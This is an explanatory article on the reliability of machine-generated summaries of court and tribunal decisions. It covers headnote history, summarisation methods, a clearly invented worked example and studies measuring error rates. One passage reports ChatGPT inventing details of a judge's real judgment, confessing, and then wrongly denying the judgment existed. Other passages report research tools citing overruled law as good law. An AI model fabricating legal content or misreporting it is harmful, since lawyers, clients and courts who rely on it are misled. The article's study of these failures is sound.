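# Machine-generated summaries of court and tribunal decisions: reliability, checking and who answers for errors

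## What is a case summary, and what may a lawyer use it for?

A case summary is a short account of a decision, the full written ruling in which a court or tribunal gives its result and reasons. Decisions can run to hundreds of pages. In common-law countries such as the United States, England and Australia, much of the law comes from past decisions, so lawyers have to search a very large number of them for the few that are relevant to a client's problem. For well over a century, they have used summaries written by editors and court officials to find them.

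Software now writes these summaries too, mostly with language models, which are programs that have learned from large amounts of text to produce new text. A generated summary is one written by software, whoever publishes it. Lawyers read generated summaries when they advise clients and prepare court filings, and some of these summaries misstate what was decided. Courts settled what a lawyer may do with a summary long before software wrote any, so this section begins with summaries written by people and the decisions they describe.

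### What a decision contains

Most decisions have the same parts, though judges label them differently or not at all. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hawley v. Diller* (1900), a dispute over public land, can serve as an example.

The case arose under the Timber and Stone Act of 1878, which let a person buy government land that was good for timber and unfit for farming, after swearing that the purchase was not a speculation. A man in Washington Territory claimed a tract and sold it on the day he received his certificate. The buyer resold it to a group that included Hawley. The Land Department then investigated, concluded that the land was farmland and the claim speculative, and cancelled the claim. A later applicant, Diller, received the patent, the document that transfers legal title from the government.

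The procedural history is the route the dispute took to the court: Hawley's group sued, and the case came up from the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. The issue is the question the court has to answer, here whether an exception in the Act protected Hawley's group. The Act made fraudulent claims void except in the hands of "bona fide purchasers", people who buy in good faith without knowing of the fraud. In its reasons, the Court explained that before the patent issues a claimant has at most an equitable title, a right to the land that falls short of legal ownership, and that whoever buys such a right takes it with all the defects it already had. The outcome was that Hawley's group lost. The justices were unanimous, so *Hawley* has no dissent, which is the opinion of a judge who would have decided the case the other way. A dissent is not law, although it can read as if it were.

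The holding is the point of law that a decision settles. Whether later courts must follow it depends mostly on rank. A court must follow the holdings of the courts above it in its own system, and can treat those of other systems as merely persuasive. An obiter remark is something a judge says that was not needed to decide the case, and it binds nobody, however firmly the judge puts it. Decisions rarely mark which sentences state the holding and which are obiter, so a reader has to work out the holding from the facts, the issue and the outcome. The hard part is usually deciding how broadly to state it. A narrow version of the holding in *Hawley* would be that people who buy a claim before the patent issues have no protection if the Land Department cancels the claim before the patent issues. Without the condition about cancellation, that statement would still sound like *Hawley* but would cover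 many more people.

A decision can also lose its force after the court publishes it. A higher court may reverse it, a later court may overrule it, and other courts may limit it to its own facts. The text of the decision does not show this later treatment, so even an accurate summary of an overruled decision will mislead anyone who takes it as a statement of current law. Lawyers check later treatment separately, using services that list the later decisions citing an earlier one.

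Tribunals are bodies outside the ordinary courts that decide disputes in one field, such as tax, immigration, employment or welfare benefits. Their decisions have the same parts as court decisions but usually less legal force. In the United Kingdom, a decision of the First-tier Tribunal does not bind later panels, but the First-tier Tribunal must follow rulings on law by the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from it. In the United States, the Board of Immigration Appeals designates a small share of its decisions as precedents, and the rest generally bind only the parties. Many first-level tribunals publish only some of their decisions or none, and the published ones often have no editor's summary. A summary of a tribunal decision therefore has to identify the tribunal and its level, or the reader cannot tell whether the ruling binds anyone.

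### Who writes headnotes, and what they are for

The traditional summary is the headnote, which appears before the text of the decision and is usually written by an editor, not the judge. At the United States Supreme Court, an official called the Reporter of Decisions writes the headnote, known as the "syllabus", and the justices occasionally edit it. The federal appeals courts historically had no such official and left the reporting of their decisions to a private company, West Publishing. In New South Wales, a practising barrister or solicitor drafts the headnote for the authorised law reports, an assistant editor reviews it, the lawyers who argued the case may comment on it, and the court approves it.

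Commercial databases add their own summaries. According to LexisNexis' *Caselaw Summaries and Headnotes*, a summary in the company's database describes how the case reached the court, gives an overview of the facts and the holding, and states the outcome. Separate headnotes give the key legal points, which the company's attorney-editors draw directly from the court's language. Using the court's own words lowers the risk of misstating them, but an editor can still choose the wrong passage and present an obiter remark as a key legal point.

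Lawyers use headnotes to find and sort decisions. On Westlaw, the other large American database, a number in the text of a decision links to the headnote for that point, which links to later decisions that cite the case for the same point. A lawyer who has one relevant decision can find related ones this way in a few minutes. In its research guide, Stanford Law School calls headnotes excellent tools for this purpose but tells students never to cite them, only the text the judge wrote.

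That division of labour guards better against headnotes that make a decision look more useful than it is than against headnotes that leave out the point that mattered. The lawyer will discover the first mistake on reading the decision. With the second, the lawyer will probably never open the decision, so a rule about citation doesn't help.

### Detroit Timber

The standard authority for the rule is *United States v. Detroit Timber and Lumber Co.* (1906), which concerned 44 tracts of timberland and the same 1878 Act. The government alleged fraud in the original claims, and the company answered that it was a bona fide purchaser. In reply, the government's lawyers relied on the headnote to *Hawley*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court's reporter had written that someone who buys from the original claimant "cannot be regarded as a bona fide purchaser" under the Act unless the purchase comes after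 the government has issued the patent.

Read literally, that would have defeated the company's defence. But *Hawley* was about buyers whose claim the Land Department had cancelled while the government still held legal title. The headnote turned this into a rule about everyone who buys before a patent issues, whatever happens afterwards. This is a misstated holding, meaning a wrong account of what a real decision decided. The error is fairly subtle because the statute is the right one and the premise about equitable title comes from the Court's reasoning, but the conclusion is too broad.

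*The Annotated Bobblehead Justice David J. Brewer*, from the University of Minnesota Law Library, credits Justice David Brewer with the majority's passage on headnotes. Brewer wrote that the court does not write the headnote and that the headnote does not "state its decision". The reporter writes it, giving his own understanding of the case, for the convenience of lawyers searching the reports. Brewer then added that this particular headnote was also "a misinterpretation of the scope of the decision". The first point was enough to defeat the citation, so a lawyer who cites even an accurate headnote as law makes the same mistake. The Court went on to find that the company was a bona fide purchaser, which it could not have been under the headnote's version of the law.

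Most of the justices who decided *Detroit Timber* were well placed to judge the headnote to *Hawley*, because seven of the nine had also sat in that case, which was unanimous. Of those seven, Brewer wrote the opinion in *Detroit Timber*, four joined it and two dissented, including Justice John Marshall Harlan, who had written *Hawley*. His dissent suggests that the reach of *Hawley* was open to argument even among the justices who had decided it, though a dissent from the result does not show that he approved of the headnote.

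Brewer's opinion acknowledged that statutes in some states prescribe a different rule. In Ohio, from 1858 onward, lawyers looked to the syllabus of a state supreme court decision for the law it laid down. A summary's authority therefore depends on whether the court has adopted it as its own statement of the law, and in most places the court has not. The U.S. Supreme Court now puts a notice to that effect on its newly released opinions, citing *Detroit Timber*, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Explaining the First Citation in Every Supreme Court Slip Opinion* traces the notice back to the government's mistake in that case. The best-known sentences in *Detroit Timber* are arguably obiter themselves, because the Court had to say what *Hawley* decided in order to dispose of the case but did not have to say anything general about who writes headnotes.

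### Santa Clara

The judges in *Detroit Timber* caught the error, but a headnote that the same reporter, J. C. Bancroft Davis, had written twenty years earlier stayed in use much longer. It was for the U.S. Supreme Court's 1886 decision in *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad Company*, a case about unpaid railroad taxes. The railroad argued that the tax violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to deny any person the equal protection of the laws. Justice Harlan's opinion for the Court did not reach that argument. It held that the whole tax failed because a state board had wrongly included trackside fences in its valuation and the record did not allow anyone to separate the fences from the rest.

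The first sentence of the headnote nonetheless states that the railroad companies "are persons within the intent of the clause". A few paragraphs later, the same reporter's introductory note states that the Court "passed by these questions". The note also reports that, before the argument began, Chief Justice Morrison Waite said the Court did not want to hear counsel on whether the clause covered these corporations, because all the justices thought it did.

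Harkins (2014), in *The Uneasy Relationship*, reconstructs how the remark got there. Davis wrote to Waite sixteen days after the decision. He copied out a memorandum that reported in indirect speech what Waite had said four months before, and asked whether it was right. Waite answered that it was accurate enough and let Davis decide whether to mention it at all, "inasmuch as we avoided meeting the constitutional question in the decisions". Davis then printed the remark as a direct quotation, added wording about equal protection that was not in the letter, and placed the headnote above it. Harkins thinks that Davis meant to mislead. The letters don't prove that, but they show that Davis knew the question was undecided. Readers could also learn that it was undecided from Justice Stephen Field's separate opinion, in which he regretted that the Court had not decided the question.

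Later judges cited the headnote anyway. According to Harkins, the Supreme Court's majority opinion in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* cited it in 1978, ninety-two years later, and the dissent cited the reporter's commentary. Other publishers' editions of *Santa Clara* would have given a different impression, because West's had no such headnote and another put a similar one last of four.

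Scholars still describe the case in different ways. Karlan, in *Me, Inc*, writes that the Court "casually affirmed" that corporations are persons under the Amendment. That is probably right about what the justices believed, but as a description of the holding it is hard to reconcile with Harlan's opinion, which found no need to consider the constitutional questions. Reclaim Democracy!'s *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (2012) also says that the justices issued no opinion on the point, but adds that this no longer mattered legally once later decisions had cited the case for it. A wrong summary has no authority of its own, but a later court can give authority to what it says by relying on it.

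### From the court to the client

The court writes a decision, a publisher or a software tool condenses it, and a lawyer reads the summary and then tells a client or a judge what the law is. In *Detroit Timber*, the reporter introduced an error that the government's lawyers missed and the judges caught. In *Santa Clara*, the judges missed the error too.

Software changes the second step, most obviously by increasing the number of decisions that can be summarised. The editor of the New South Wales reports selects a fraction of the thousands of judgments that the state's Supreme Court delivers each year, and only those receive the drafting, review and approval described above. A publisher can run a language model over every decision in a collection, including tribunal decisions that no editor would have reached, and some public legal databases already carry generated summaries. This is a real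 advantage, because many of those decisions would realistically have had no summary otherwise.

A generated summary also has no author like Davis. Lawyers knew who had written the Supreme Court's headnotes, and a legal periodical complained in 1908, after Davis's death, that many of them "entirely fail to show what the court decided". Brewer could call the *Hawley* headnote one man's understanding of a case and explain why that understanding was wrong. A company may put its name to a generated summary, but often no editor has read the decision and formed a view of it that anyone could question.

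The third change is that a lawyer can have a summary made on demand, for one matter and in answer to one question. Every law library had the same printed *Hawley* headnote, so when the Supreme Court rejected it, every reader knew which sentence to distrust. A summary made on demand may be seen by only one person, and a second request can produce different wording. The lawyer who asked for the summary is the first person who could notice an error. The opposing lawyers and the judge could also notice it if the summary goes into a court filing, but if it goes into advice to a client, perhaps nobody else will read the decision.

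## How does software summarise a court decision, and how does it go wrong?

A lawyer who asks software to summarise a decision gets a few fluent paragraphs that rarely show which method it used. The method matters because some errors are common with one and nearly impossible with another.

### Copying sentences and writing new ones

The older method is extractive summarisation, in which software selects sentences from the decision and copies them. Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh (2024), in *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models*, tried five such programs on decisions of the UK and Indian supreme courts. One of them, CaseSummarizer, scores each sentence by its words, giving more weight to words that are frequent in the decision but rare in others. It adjusts the scores for dates, names and closeness to a heading, then copies the top sentences. Another, BertSum, learns from examples,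 in this case 7,030 Indian decisions with headnotes by legal experts. For each headnote sentence, the researchers found the three sentences in the decision with the closest wording, then trained the program to pick out sentences like those.

A program that only copies sentences from a decision cannot invent a date or a statute, but it can still mislead, because the meaning of a sentence depends on the text around it. A judge may write "counsel submitted as follows" and then set out the submission for two pages. Any sentence the program copies from those pages will read like the judge's own view.

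In abstractive summarisation, a language model writes new sentences. The software sends it a prompt containing the decision and an instruction such as "Summarize the document in 300 words". The model then writes the summary a word or part of a word at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. The result usually reads better than a string of copied sentences, and it can put into one line a point that the judge spread over ten pages. But nothing in the process restricts the model to what the decision contains. Deroy and colleagues tested a model called Legal-LED, which had been trained on documents about lawsuits by the US securities regulator. Its summary of an Indian Supreme Court decision mentioned a "U.S. District Court for the District of Ludhiana", although Ludhiana is a city in Punjab.

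Some systems combine the methods. In one, CaseSummarizer cut each decision to 1,500 words and a language model rewrote what was left. This keeps the input short, but the model has no access to anything CaseSummarizer removed.

### Splitting long decisions

A few years ago, most decisions were too long for a language model to process at once. Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh (2023), in *How Ready are Pre-trained Abstractive Models and LLMs*, used OpenAI models with a limit of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), or about 3,000 English words, for the prompt and summary combined. The Indian decisions they summarised averaged more than 4,300 words, so they split each decision into pieces of at most 1,024 words, had the model summarise each piece separately, and joined the summaries in the original order.

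Every piece got the same share of the final summary. The UK decisions in the 2024 tests averaged about 14,500 words, and the court's own press summaries averaged about 1,100. A decision of average length therefore made 15 pieces, and each full piece got roughly 77 words of summary, whether it contained the holding or the procedural history. The researchers acknowledged the problem but had no simple way to tell beforehand which pieces mattered most.

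Cutting a decision into pieces can also separate a rule from its exception. Developers often let the pieces overlap, so that each one begins with the last few words of the one before. In *CanLegalRAGBench*, Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) cut up Canadian decisions for a search system, using an overlap of 128 characters, or about twenty words. An overlap of that size can preserve a sentence that the cut would have split, but it can't keep a rule together with a condition that the judge states three pages later.

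A more elaborate method, hierarchical merging, joins the results in stages. *LexSumm and LexT5* (2024) includes one prompt for summarising part of a legal document and another for combining the summaries of several consecutive parts into one. The software repeats the second step until one summary remains.

Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tested the method on US court documents of more than 100,000 tokens and warned that repeated merging can amplify unsupported statements. In the ordinary version, the model merges the earlier summaries without seeing the decision itself, so it cannot check them against the original. The results improved when the researchers included passages from the original alongside the summaries.

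### Whole decisions and section-by-section prompts

The length limit has mostly gone, as some models now accept a million tokens or more. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, collected 236 US Supreme Court decisions that overruled earlier ones. The median decision was about 17,600 words long, and the longest was about 116,000 words, or roughly 155,000 tokens, which is less than a sixth of what a million-token model can accept.

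Courts and firms that run smaller models on their own computers still split decisions into parts, summarise each part and merge the summaries. *CourtPressGER* (Nagl, Elganayni and colleagues, 2025) compared press releases that models drafted for German federal decisions, once from the whole text and once from merged summaries. Another model graded the drafts out of ten. GPT-4o scored 7.8 with merged summaries and 8.0 with the whole text, while Mistral, a much smaller model, scored 5.0 and 6.3. Splitting may therefore do the most harm to the work of small models, which are the most likely to need it.

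Having the whole text doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well. Zhang and colleagues gave five models the full text of each overruling decision and asked which earlier case or cases it had overruled. The best, a model from mid-2025, gave a complete answer 73% of the time. *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled two cases, but one answer named only one of them. Other wrong answers named a case that the Court had merely cited. Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026), in *Gavel*, found that models left out important information more often than they invented information, and that most did worse as the material got longer. They used the complete record of each lawsuit, often dozens of documents, so a single decision should be easier. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, but removing the 2023 limit on text length did not in itself ensure that a model would identify the sentences that matter.

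Errors have also become harder to notice since 2023. Early summaries sometimes ran two sentences together or stopped halfway through one, so readers could at least tell that something was wrong. Current models write clean prose whether or not the content is right.

Software can also request a summary in parts, with separate prompts for the facts, issues, decision and reasons. This makes some omissions visible, because a missing answer leaves a gap. Dou and colleagues tried something similar with a checklist of 26 items, such as the filing date and the remedy sought. A model that filled in the checklist by going through the documents piece by piece recovered on average 28 percentage points more of the expected information than the leading models' ordinary summaries did.

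A form has a space for a holding even when the decision has none, as when a tribunal simply disbelieves a witness, and a language model will tend to fill that space anyway. The issues can also vary between runs. In *Augmented Question-guided Retrieval (AQgR) of Indian Case Law* (2025), a model drafted legal issues for a search system and produced different ones on every run, some general and others specific to the facts. A broadly worded issue tends to lead to a broadly worded holding, so two runs on the same decision could easily give different accounts of what it settled.

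### What the model has to work from

All of this assumes that the model has the text of the decision. In practice, the same chatbot can produce a summary whether it has the full text, fragments of it, or none of it.

If the user uploads or pastes in the decision, the model works from the full text, and the user can check the summary against it.

If the user gives only a case name or a question, a retrieval system may look for the text. Software has already split every decision in a database into pieces and turned each piece into a list of numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings have similar numbers. The system converts the user's request in the same way, finds the pieces with the closest numbers, and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes from those pieces, which may not include the page with the outcome.

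Passages on a similar topic can involve different law. Zhao and colleagues had a language model write test questions in the style of real users. One was about a former partner who kept entering the user's house uninvited, and two of their systems returned a passage about police who had entered a murder suspect's home without permission. One possible remedy is to sort the sentences by function before the search. In *Rhetorical-Role-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Legal Question Answering over Indian Supreme Court Judgments* (2026), software labels each sentence as, for example, a fact, an argument, a lower court's ruling or part of the court's own reasoning, and keeps sentences with the same label together. That should help with questions about the reasoning, provided the labels are right.

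A retrieved passage may also come from a different decision that discusses the one the user asked about. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested research tools then sold by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Lexis+ AI described the rule in a California case, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez* for it, although *Lopez* had overruled *Arturo D.* A court has to describe a rule to reject it, so a passage containing only the description can look like support for the rule.

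If the model is given no document and retrieves none, it writes from patterns it learned in training. This can work for a famous decision, because the training text probably included many discussions of it, but a decision from last week cannot be in that text. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) tested models this way, giving them only a case's name and citation and asking whether the court had affirmed or reversed the lower court.

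In July 2026, Judge Douglas Humphreys of Australia's Federal Circuit and Family Court was hearing a student visa case in which the applicant, who had no lawyer, had used ChatGPT to help with his written submissions. "Out of curiosity", the judge asked ChatGPT about a recent judgment of his own, which was already on AustLII, a free public database of Australian law. QLS Proctor's *Curious judge exposes ChatGPT’s tendency to fabricate* quotes ChatGPT's eventual reply: "I completely fabricated those details." The rest of the reply suggests that its earlier answers had included a summary dismissal, commentary on the case by law firms, and literary quotations from the judge.

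The judge's account does not settle whether ChatGPT searched the web during the conversation, but the answers look as if they came from its training alone. It made no difference that the judgment was freely available, because a model can only use text that is in its prompt or was in its training data. The confession also deserves some caution. In it, ChatGPT went on to deny that there had been any such judgment the previous Friday, apparently still without having the text, so the confession was no better as evidence of what the judge had decided than the story it replaced.

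### A worked example

The following tribunal decision is invented.

> **Orrin v Benefits Agency** (12 May 2025)
>
> 1. Ms Orrin appeals against the Agency's demand that she repay £1,800 in housing benefit, which it paid her after her adult son moved in.
>
> 2. She reported the move by telephone. The 2019 Rules, which ceased to apply on 31 March 2025, required claimants to "notify" the Agency of such changes.
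>
> 3. Under those Rules, a telephone call is sufficient notice if the Agency recorded it at the time. The Agency recorded this one.
>
> 4. We would probably say the same of a text message, but Ms Orrin did not send one.
>
> 5. The Agency argues that Ms Orrin must repay anyway because she should have noticed the overpayment. Mr Hale, dissenting, agrees. The majority holds that a claimant who has given notice may rely on the Agency's calculations.
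>
> 6. We allow the appeal, so Ms Orrin does not have to repay the £1,800.

Suppose that in November 2025 a higher tribunal reversed this decision and ruled that notice under the 2019 Rules had to be in writing. In 2026, a lawyer asks for a summary of *Orrin* and gets this:

> Ms Orrin appealed against a demand that she repay £1,800 in housing benefit, which the Agency had paid her after her adult son moved in with her in June 2024. The tribunal held that claimants can notify the Agency of a change of circumstances by telephone or text message. However, it dismissed the appeal, finding that Ms Orrin should have noticed the overpayment and therefore had to repay it.

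| Error | What the summary does | What a reader needs in order to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed outcome | Reports that the tribunal dismissed the appeal | The decision (paragraph 6) |
| Lost condition | Leaves out that the Agency must have recorded the call | The decision (paragraph 3) |
| Obiter remark given as holding | Treats text messages as settled | The decision (paragraph 4) |
| Party's argument and dissent given as the tribunal's view | Reports that Ms Orrin should have noticed the overpayment | The decision (paragraph 5) |
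| Invented detail | Dates the son's move to June 2024 | The decision, which gives no date; only other sources could show the real one |
| Omission | Leaves out that the 2019 Rules have ended | The decision (paragraph 2) |
| Silence about a later appeal | Presents the ruling as if it still stood | Other sources only |

A reader cannot detect any of these errors from the summary alone. The errors even make one another more plausible, because a tribunal that accepted the Agency's argument would logically dismiss the appeal. If the summary had kept the majority's reasoning and changed only the outcome, a careful reader could have noticed the contradiction.

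Reversed outcomes and misattributed arguments often arise because decisions spend many pages on views the court goes on to reject. *Hallucination-Free?* gives examples from Westlaw's research tool. One answer stated that the court in *Doo v. Packwood* had found a ban on running a grocery store potentially unenforceable. The trial court had found the ban unenforceable, but the appeal court reversed that finding. Another answer stated that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised users' intellectual property in a video game, when the court was only quoting the defendant company's announcement. A lawyer who searched the *Bragg* decision for those words would find them, and might not read far enough back to see that they were the company's.

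A summary that leaves out a condition can share nearly every word with the correct version. The *Hawley* headnote made this error long before computers. To test software that detects false holdings, researchers for *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) had a language model write realistic ones. They instructed it to delete a holding's limiting words or, if it had none, to add some. Other instructions included switching which side bears the burden of proof. Such errors also occur unintentionally, and Zhao and colleagues found confusion between "shall not" and "may not" in their systems' answers.

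The obiter remark is harder to catch by comparing the summary with the decision, because paragraph 4 of *Orrin* does discuss text messages and favour them. The reader has to notice that Ms Orrin never sent one, so the tribunal did not need to decide the point. Most lawyers would see this at once, but a client making the same comparison might not.

Invented details are usually the easiest to check, because a reader can search the decision for a name or a number. In the 2024 tests by Deroy and colleagues, one summary gave two sums, 26,500 and 27,000 rupees, where the decision had 29,500. Another gave a figure of 4.5 million, which the researchers think the model put together from "$2.5m" and "Clause 4.5". A detail that is missing from the decision may still be true. Ms Orrin's son may have moved in during June 2024, but the decision does not support that statement.

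Omissions are hard to notice because they give the reader nothing to search for. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a South Korean study, gave models a court decision and a statement about it, such as a candidate summary, and asked whether the statement was correct. In one decision, the Supreme Court held a mortgage contract void because a party lacked the capacity to make decisions. One model accepted a summary that stated this conclusion correctly but left out the evidence of incapacity and the Court's answer to the lower court's reasoning. The study points out that a reader without the decision would have little sign that anything was missing. Omissions can also matter more than they appear to. In *Orrin*, a lawyer who doesn't know that the 2019 Rules have ended may apply the case to a claim under the new ones.

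Six of the seven errors are misreadings; the seventh is the failure to mention the appeal. A decision from May 2025 cannot mention a ruling from November, so giving the model the full text of the decision would not help. A retrieval system could supply the later ruling, but only if its database contains it and the search returns it. A lawyer who checked the summary against *Orrin* line by line would correct the other six errors but could still wrongly tell a client with a claim under the 2019 Rules that a recorded telephone call was enough.

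## How often are generated summaries of decisions wrong?

The errors in the three-sentence summary of *Orrin* were invented, and a current model would rarely do that badly. It is hard to say how often one would make even one of those errors, because researchers have tested summaries of decisions from only a few courts, mostly with models that vendors have since replaced. They have also measured different things. In one study, 96% of the numbers in the summaries also occurred in the decisions. In another, the software correctly explained the purpose of 81% of the citations, but neither figure is the share of summaries that a lawyer could safely rely on.

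### What the scores measure

The most common measure is ROUGE, which compares the wording of a generated summary with that of a human one, usually a published headnote. One version, ROUGE-2, compares pairs of neighbouring words. Recall is the share of the human summary's pairs that also occur in the generated summary, precision is the share of the generated summary's pairs that also occur in the human one, and an F1 score combines the two. Another, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that both summaries have in the same order, ignoring any words in between.

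Suppose that an editor has summarised an invented housing case like this:

> The tenant appealed on the ground that the notice was late, and the higher court affirmed the order for possession.

The sentence has 20 words and therefore 19 pairs. A generated summary that is identical except for "reversed" in place of "affirmed" loses only two of them, "court affirmed" and "affirmed the". Its ROUGE-2 score is 17/19, or 0.89, and its ROUGE-L score is 19/20, or 0.95. In a 300-word summary, the same mistake would leave 297 of 299 pairs intact, for a ROUGE-2 score of 0.99. Here is a correct summary in different words:

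> The appeal judges upheld the possession order, rejecting a complaint about late service.

The generated version shares no pair of consecutive words with the editor's version, so its ROUGE-2 score is zero. ROUGE roughly indicates whether a summary covers the same points as a headnote, but it is nearly useless for checking whether the summary states the law correctly.

Some automatic measures compare the summary with the decision instead. The simplest count how many of the numbers or names in the summary also appear in the decision. Another, SummaC, uses a model to estimate whether each sentence of the summary follows from some sentence of the decision. Counting names and numbers is good for finding invented details, but it misses real details in the wrong place. In their 2023 study, Deroy and colleagues found a ChatGPT summary of an Indian contempt case that named four people as convicted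 and sentenced when they were actually the appellants' lawyers. Because the lawyers' names appear in the decision, counting names would not detect this error.

Expert ratings are better. Lawyers or law students read the decision and the summary, then score the summary for qualities such as correctness and completeness, usually from 1 to 5. A careful lawyer will notice a reversed outcome, but the average score may still hide it, because nine scores of 5 and one of 1 average 4.6.

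Researchers can also count individual errors, but the error rate then depends on whether they report the share of statements or the share of summaries that contain errors. If one statement in a hundred is unsupported and each summary contains ten statements, up to one summary in ten has an unsupported statement, so the same tool's error rate could fairly be reported as 1% or as 10%.

### The 2023 and 2024 studies

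In 2023, Deroy and colleagues had several programs summarise 100 decisions of the Indian Supreme Court and compared the results with the published headnotes. Legal-LED, the model trained on American lawsuits, had the best ROUGE-2 F1 score, 0.26, after further training on Indian decisions. ChatGPT scored about 0.18, below the 0.24 of CaseSummarizer, which only copies sentences from the decision. ChatGPT may have scored lower mostly because the headnotes reuse the court's wording.

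It is more informative to check how many of the numbers and names in a summary also appear in the decision. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for a summary of a set length, 96% of the numbers and 92% of the names did. For Legal-LED, the figures were 82% and 72% before it was trained on Indian data, and 98% and 83% afterwards. Some of the unmatched names were probably correct, because the software used to identify names has trouble with Indian legal documents.

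The 2024 study added 100 decisions of the UK Supreme Court and newer models, including GPT-4 Turbo. Deroy and colleagues also read some of the summaries themselves and found inconsistencies or unsupported statements in "almost all" of them. This is the closest either study comes to an error rate per summary, but it is rough, because the researchers do not state how many summaries they read and they concentrated on sentences that had scored badly on the automatic measures.

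Three senior law students in India then rated summaries of 25 decisions from each court, without knowing which program had written which summary. A version of ChatGPT that could take in most decisions whole scored highest for factual accuracy, with 4.06 out of 5 on the UK decisions and 4.20 on the Indian ones. It scored lowest for informativeness, with about 3.0 on both. The students apparently found its summaries accurate but incomplete.

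CaseSummarizer scored only about 3.6 for factual accuracy, even though it copied every sentence from the decision and so got a perfect score on the automatic measures. The students may have marked down sentences that were misleading out of context. They may also have applied the scale inconsistently, since they agreed with one another less on accuracy than on any other quality.

In another experiment, the researchers used the prompt to tell the model not to include hallucinations or inconsistencies. On the Indian decisions, the share of numbers in ChatGPT's summaries that matched the decision rose from 96% to 98%. But the average summary contained 13.9 names instead of 16.5, and its overlap with the headnotes fell. At least part of the improvement came from leaving out information that could have been wrong.

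Both studies concluded that the models were not ready to summarise decisions without supervision, and the 2024 study recommended having a legal expert monitor the summaries. The scores are out of date as evidence about today's tools. The advice is less dated because it was based partly on errors like the one about the convicted lawyers, which the researchers thought automatic methods would struggle to detect.

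### Italian tax decisions

Two studies of Italian tax decisions come closer to measuring what a lawyer would want to know, because most of the graders were tax specialists. The decisions are also less tidy than those of supreme courts. Some of the judges are lawyers or accountants who sit part-time and are paid by the case, and the quality of their writing varies a good deal.

The earlier study is part of PRODIGIT, a project of the council that oversees Italy's tax judges. In *Legal Summarisation through LLMs*, Dal Pont, Galli and colleagues (2023) worked with about 1,500 first-instance and appeal decisions on registration tax. They wanted the summaries to help readers decide whether to open a decision, not to replace the *massime*, the formal statements of principle that Italian lawyers often treat as authoritative.

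Twelve tax-law experts graded a first round of summaries from 1 to 5. The programs that copied sentences from the decisions scored 3.5 to 3.9 for correctness but only 2.4 to 3.2 for completeness, so the researchers dropped them. GPT-4's ordinary summaries scored 4.25 for correctness and 4.00 for completeness, ahead of a version in which GPT-4 set out each legal issue separately.

About 80 judges, lawyers and others took part in the second round, and each program received about 50 assessments. GPT-4's ordinary summaries scored 3.54 for correctness and 3.20 for completeness, while the issue-by-issue version scored 3.75 on both. An earlier panel of twelve had given higher scores and ranked the ordinary summaries above the issue-by-issue version.

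An average of 3.54 can't be turned into an error rate. At least 15% of the ratings must have been below 4 to produce that average, but a 3 might reflect a misstated holding or just a missing detail. The researchers defined correctness as accuracy in capturing the key points, legal nuances and essential information, so a summary with no false sentences could still lose marks.

The graders also had no human-written summaries for comparison, so there is no way to tell whether a human editor would have scored better than 3.54. The project's ethics committee had limited the test to software, partly because nobody could summarize all of Italy's tax decisions by hand. Dal Pont and colleagues mention a Dutch study of older software in which graders found human-written summaries more relevant and readable than the generated ones.

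In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) returned to the Italian tax courts and used DeepSeek V3, a general-purpose model, to process 328,605 decisions for about $1,150. For each decision, the model had to identify the main legal issues, "typically one or two". It then set out the facts, legal references, reasoning and outcome for each issue, explained why the judge had cited the more important references, and wrote a summary of roughly 100 words.

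The researchers picked 50 of these decisions at random, which makes the results more trustworthy than a collection of striking examples. Two experts with doctorates in tax law graded the same 20 decisions without seeing each other's work, then split the other 30 between them.

For each decision, the expert first read the full text and listed the issues the judge had decided, without looking at the model's output. The expert then compared this list with the model's and marked any issue that the model had reported but the decision did not contain. For the matching issues, the expert listed the references the judge had relied on and compared them with the model's. Finally, the expert scored the written parts from 1 to 5. The guidelines told the experts to check, for instance, that the decision supported the facts and that the steps of the reasoning led to the conclusion.

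| What the experts graded | Result |
|---|---|
| Issues reported by the model that were in the decision | 74 of 78 |
| Issues on the expert's list that the model found | 70% for one expert, 82% for the other |
| Account of the facts | 4.68 out of 5 |
| Account of the reasoning | 4.78 out of 5 |
| Statement of the outcome | 4.89 out of 5 |
| Summary: correctness (nothing that is absent from the decision) | 4.74 out of 5 |
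| Summary: completeness | 4.85 out of 5 |
| References that were in the decision, after automatic filtering | 226 of 228 |
| References that mattered to the issue | 73% for one expert, 74% for the other |
| Explanations of why the judge cited something that were faithful | 81% |

The scores for outcomes are the most reassuring. Piccioli and colleagues do not report how many outcomes were plainly wrong, but an average of 4.89 across 74 issues means that the outcomes lost about eight points in total. An outcome with the lowest score would lose four points, so at most two can have received it. The same calculation for correctness shows that at most four of the 74 summaries can have received the lowest score. A mistake that an expert scored as a 2 or 3 could also matter to a client.

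The completeness score was 4.85 even though the model missed 18% to 30% of issues, because the experts scored each summary against its own issue and skipped issues did not lower the score. A reader might get an excellent account of whether an appeal was admissible but not learn that the court had also ruled on the tax. The model missed issues partly because the prompt asked for only one or two. The experts also disagreed about what counted as a separate issue. On the 20 shared decisions, one listed 47 issues and the other 37.

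These omissions were concentrated in a few decisions that had many issues. The share of issues found rose to 86% for one expert and 92% for the other when calculated separately for each decision and then averaged. As in *Gavel*, omissions were more common than inventions.

Accuracy was lowest for the explanations of why the judge had cited something. The experts marked each explanation right or wrong, and about one in five was wrong. This matters to lawyers, who often want to know how a court treated another decision. It also suggests that the scores above 4.6 might look less impressive if the experts had marked each summary right or wrong too.

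The filter removed any reference that software could not find in the decision. Before filtering, 31 of 264 references were wrong. Twenty of these were supposed general principles of law that the judge had not cited or that were not really principles. Among references to statutes, cases and official guidance, the error rate was 4.7%. The filter caught 29 of the 31 errors but also removed seven valid references. The two errors it missed were cases cited with the wrong court, though their number and year appeared in the decision.

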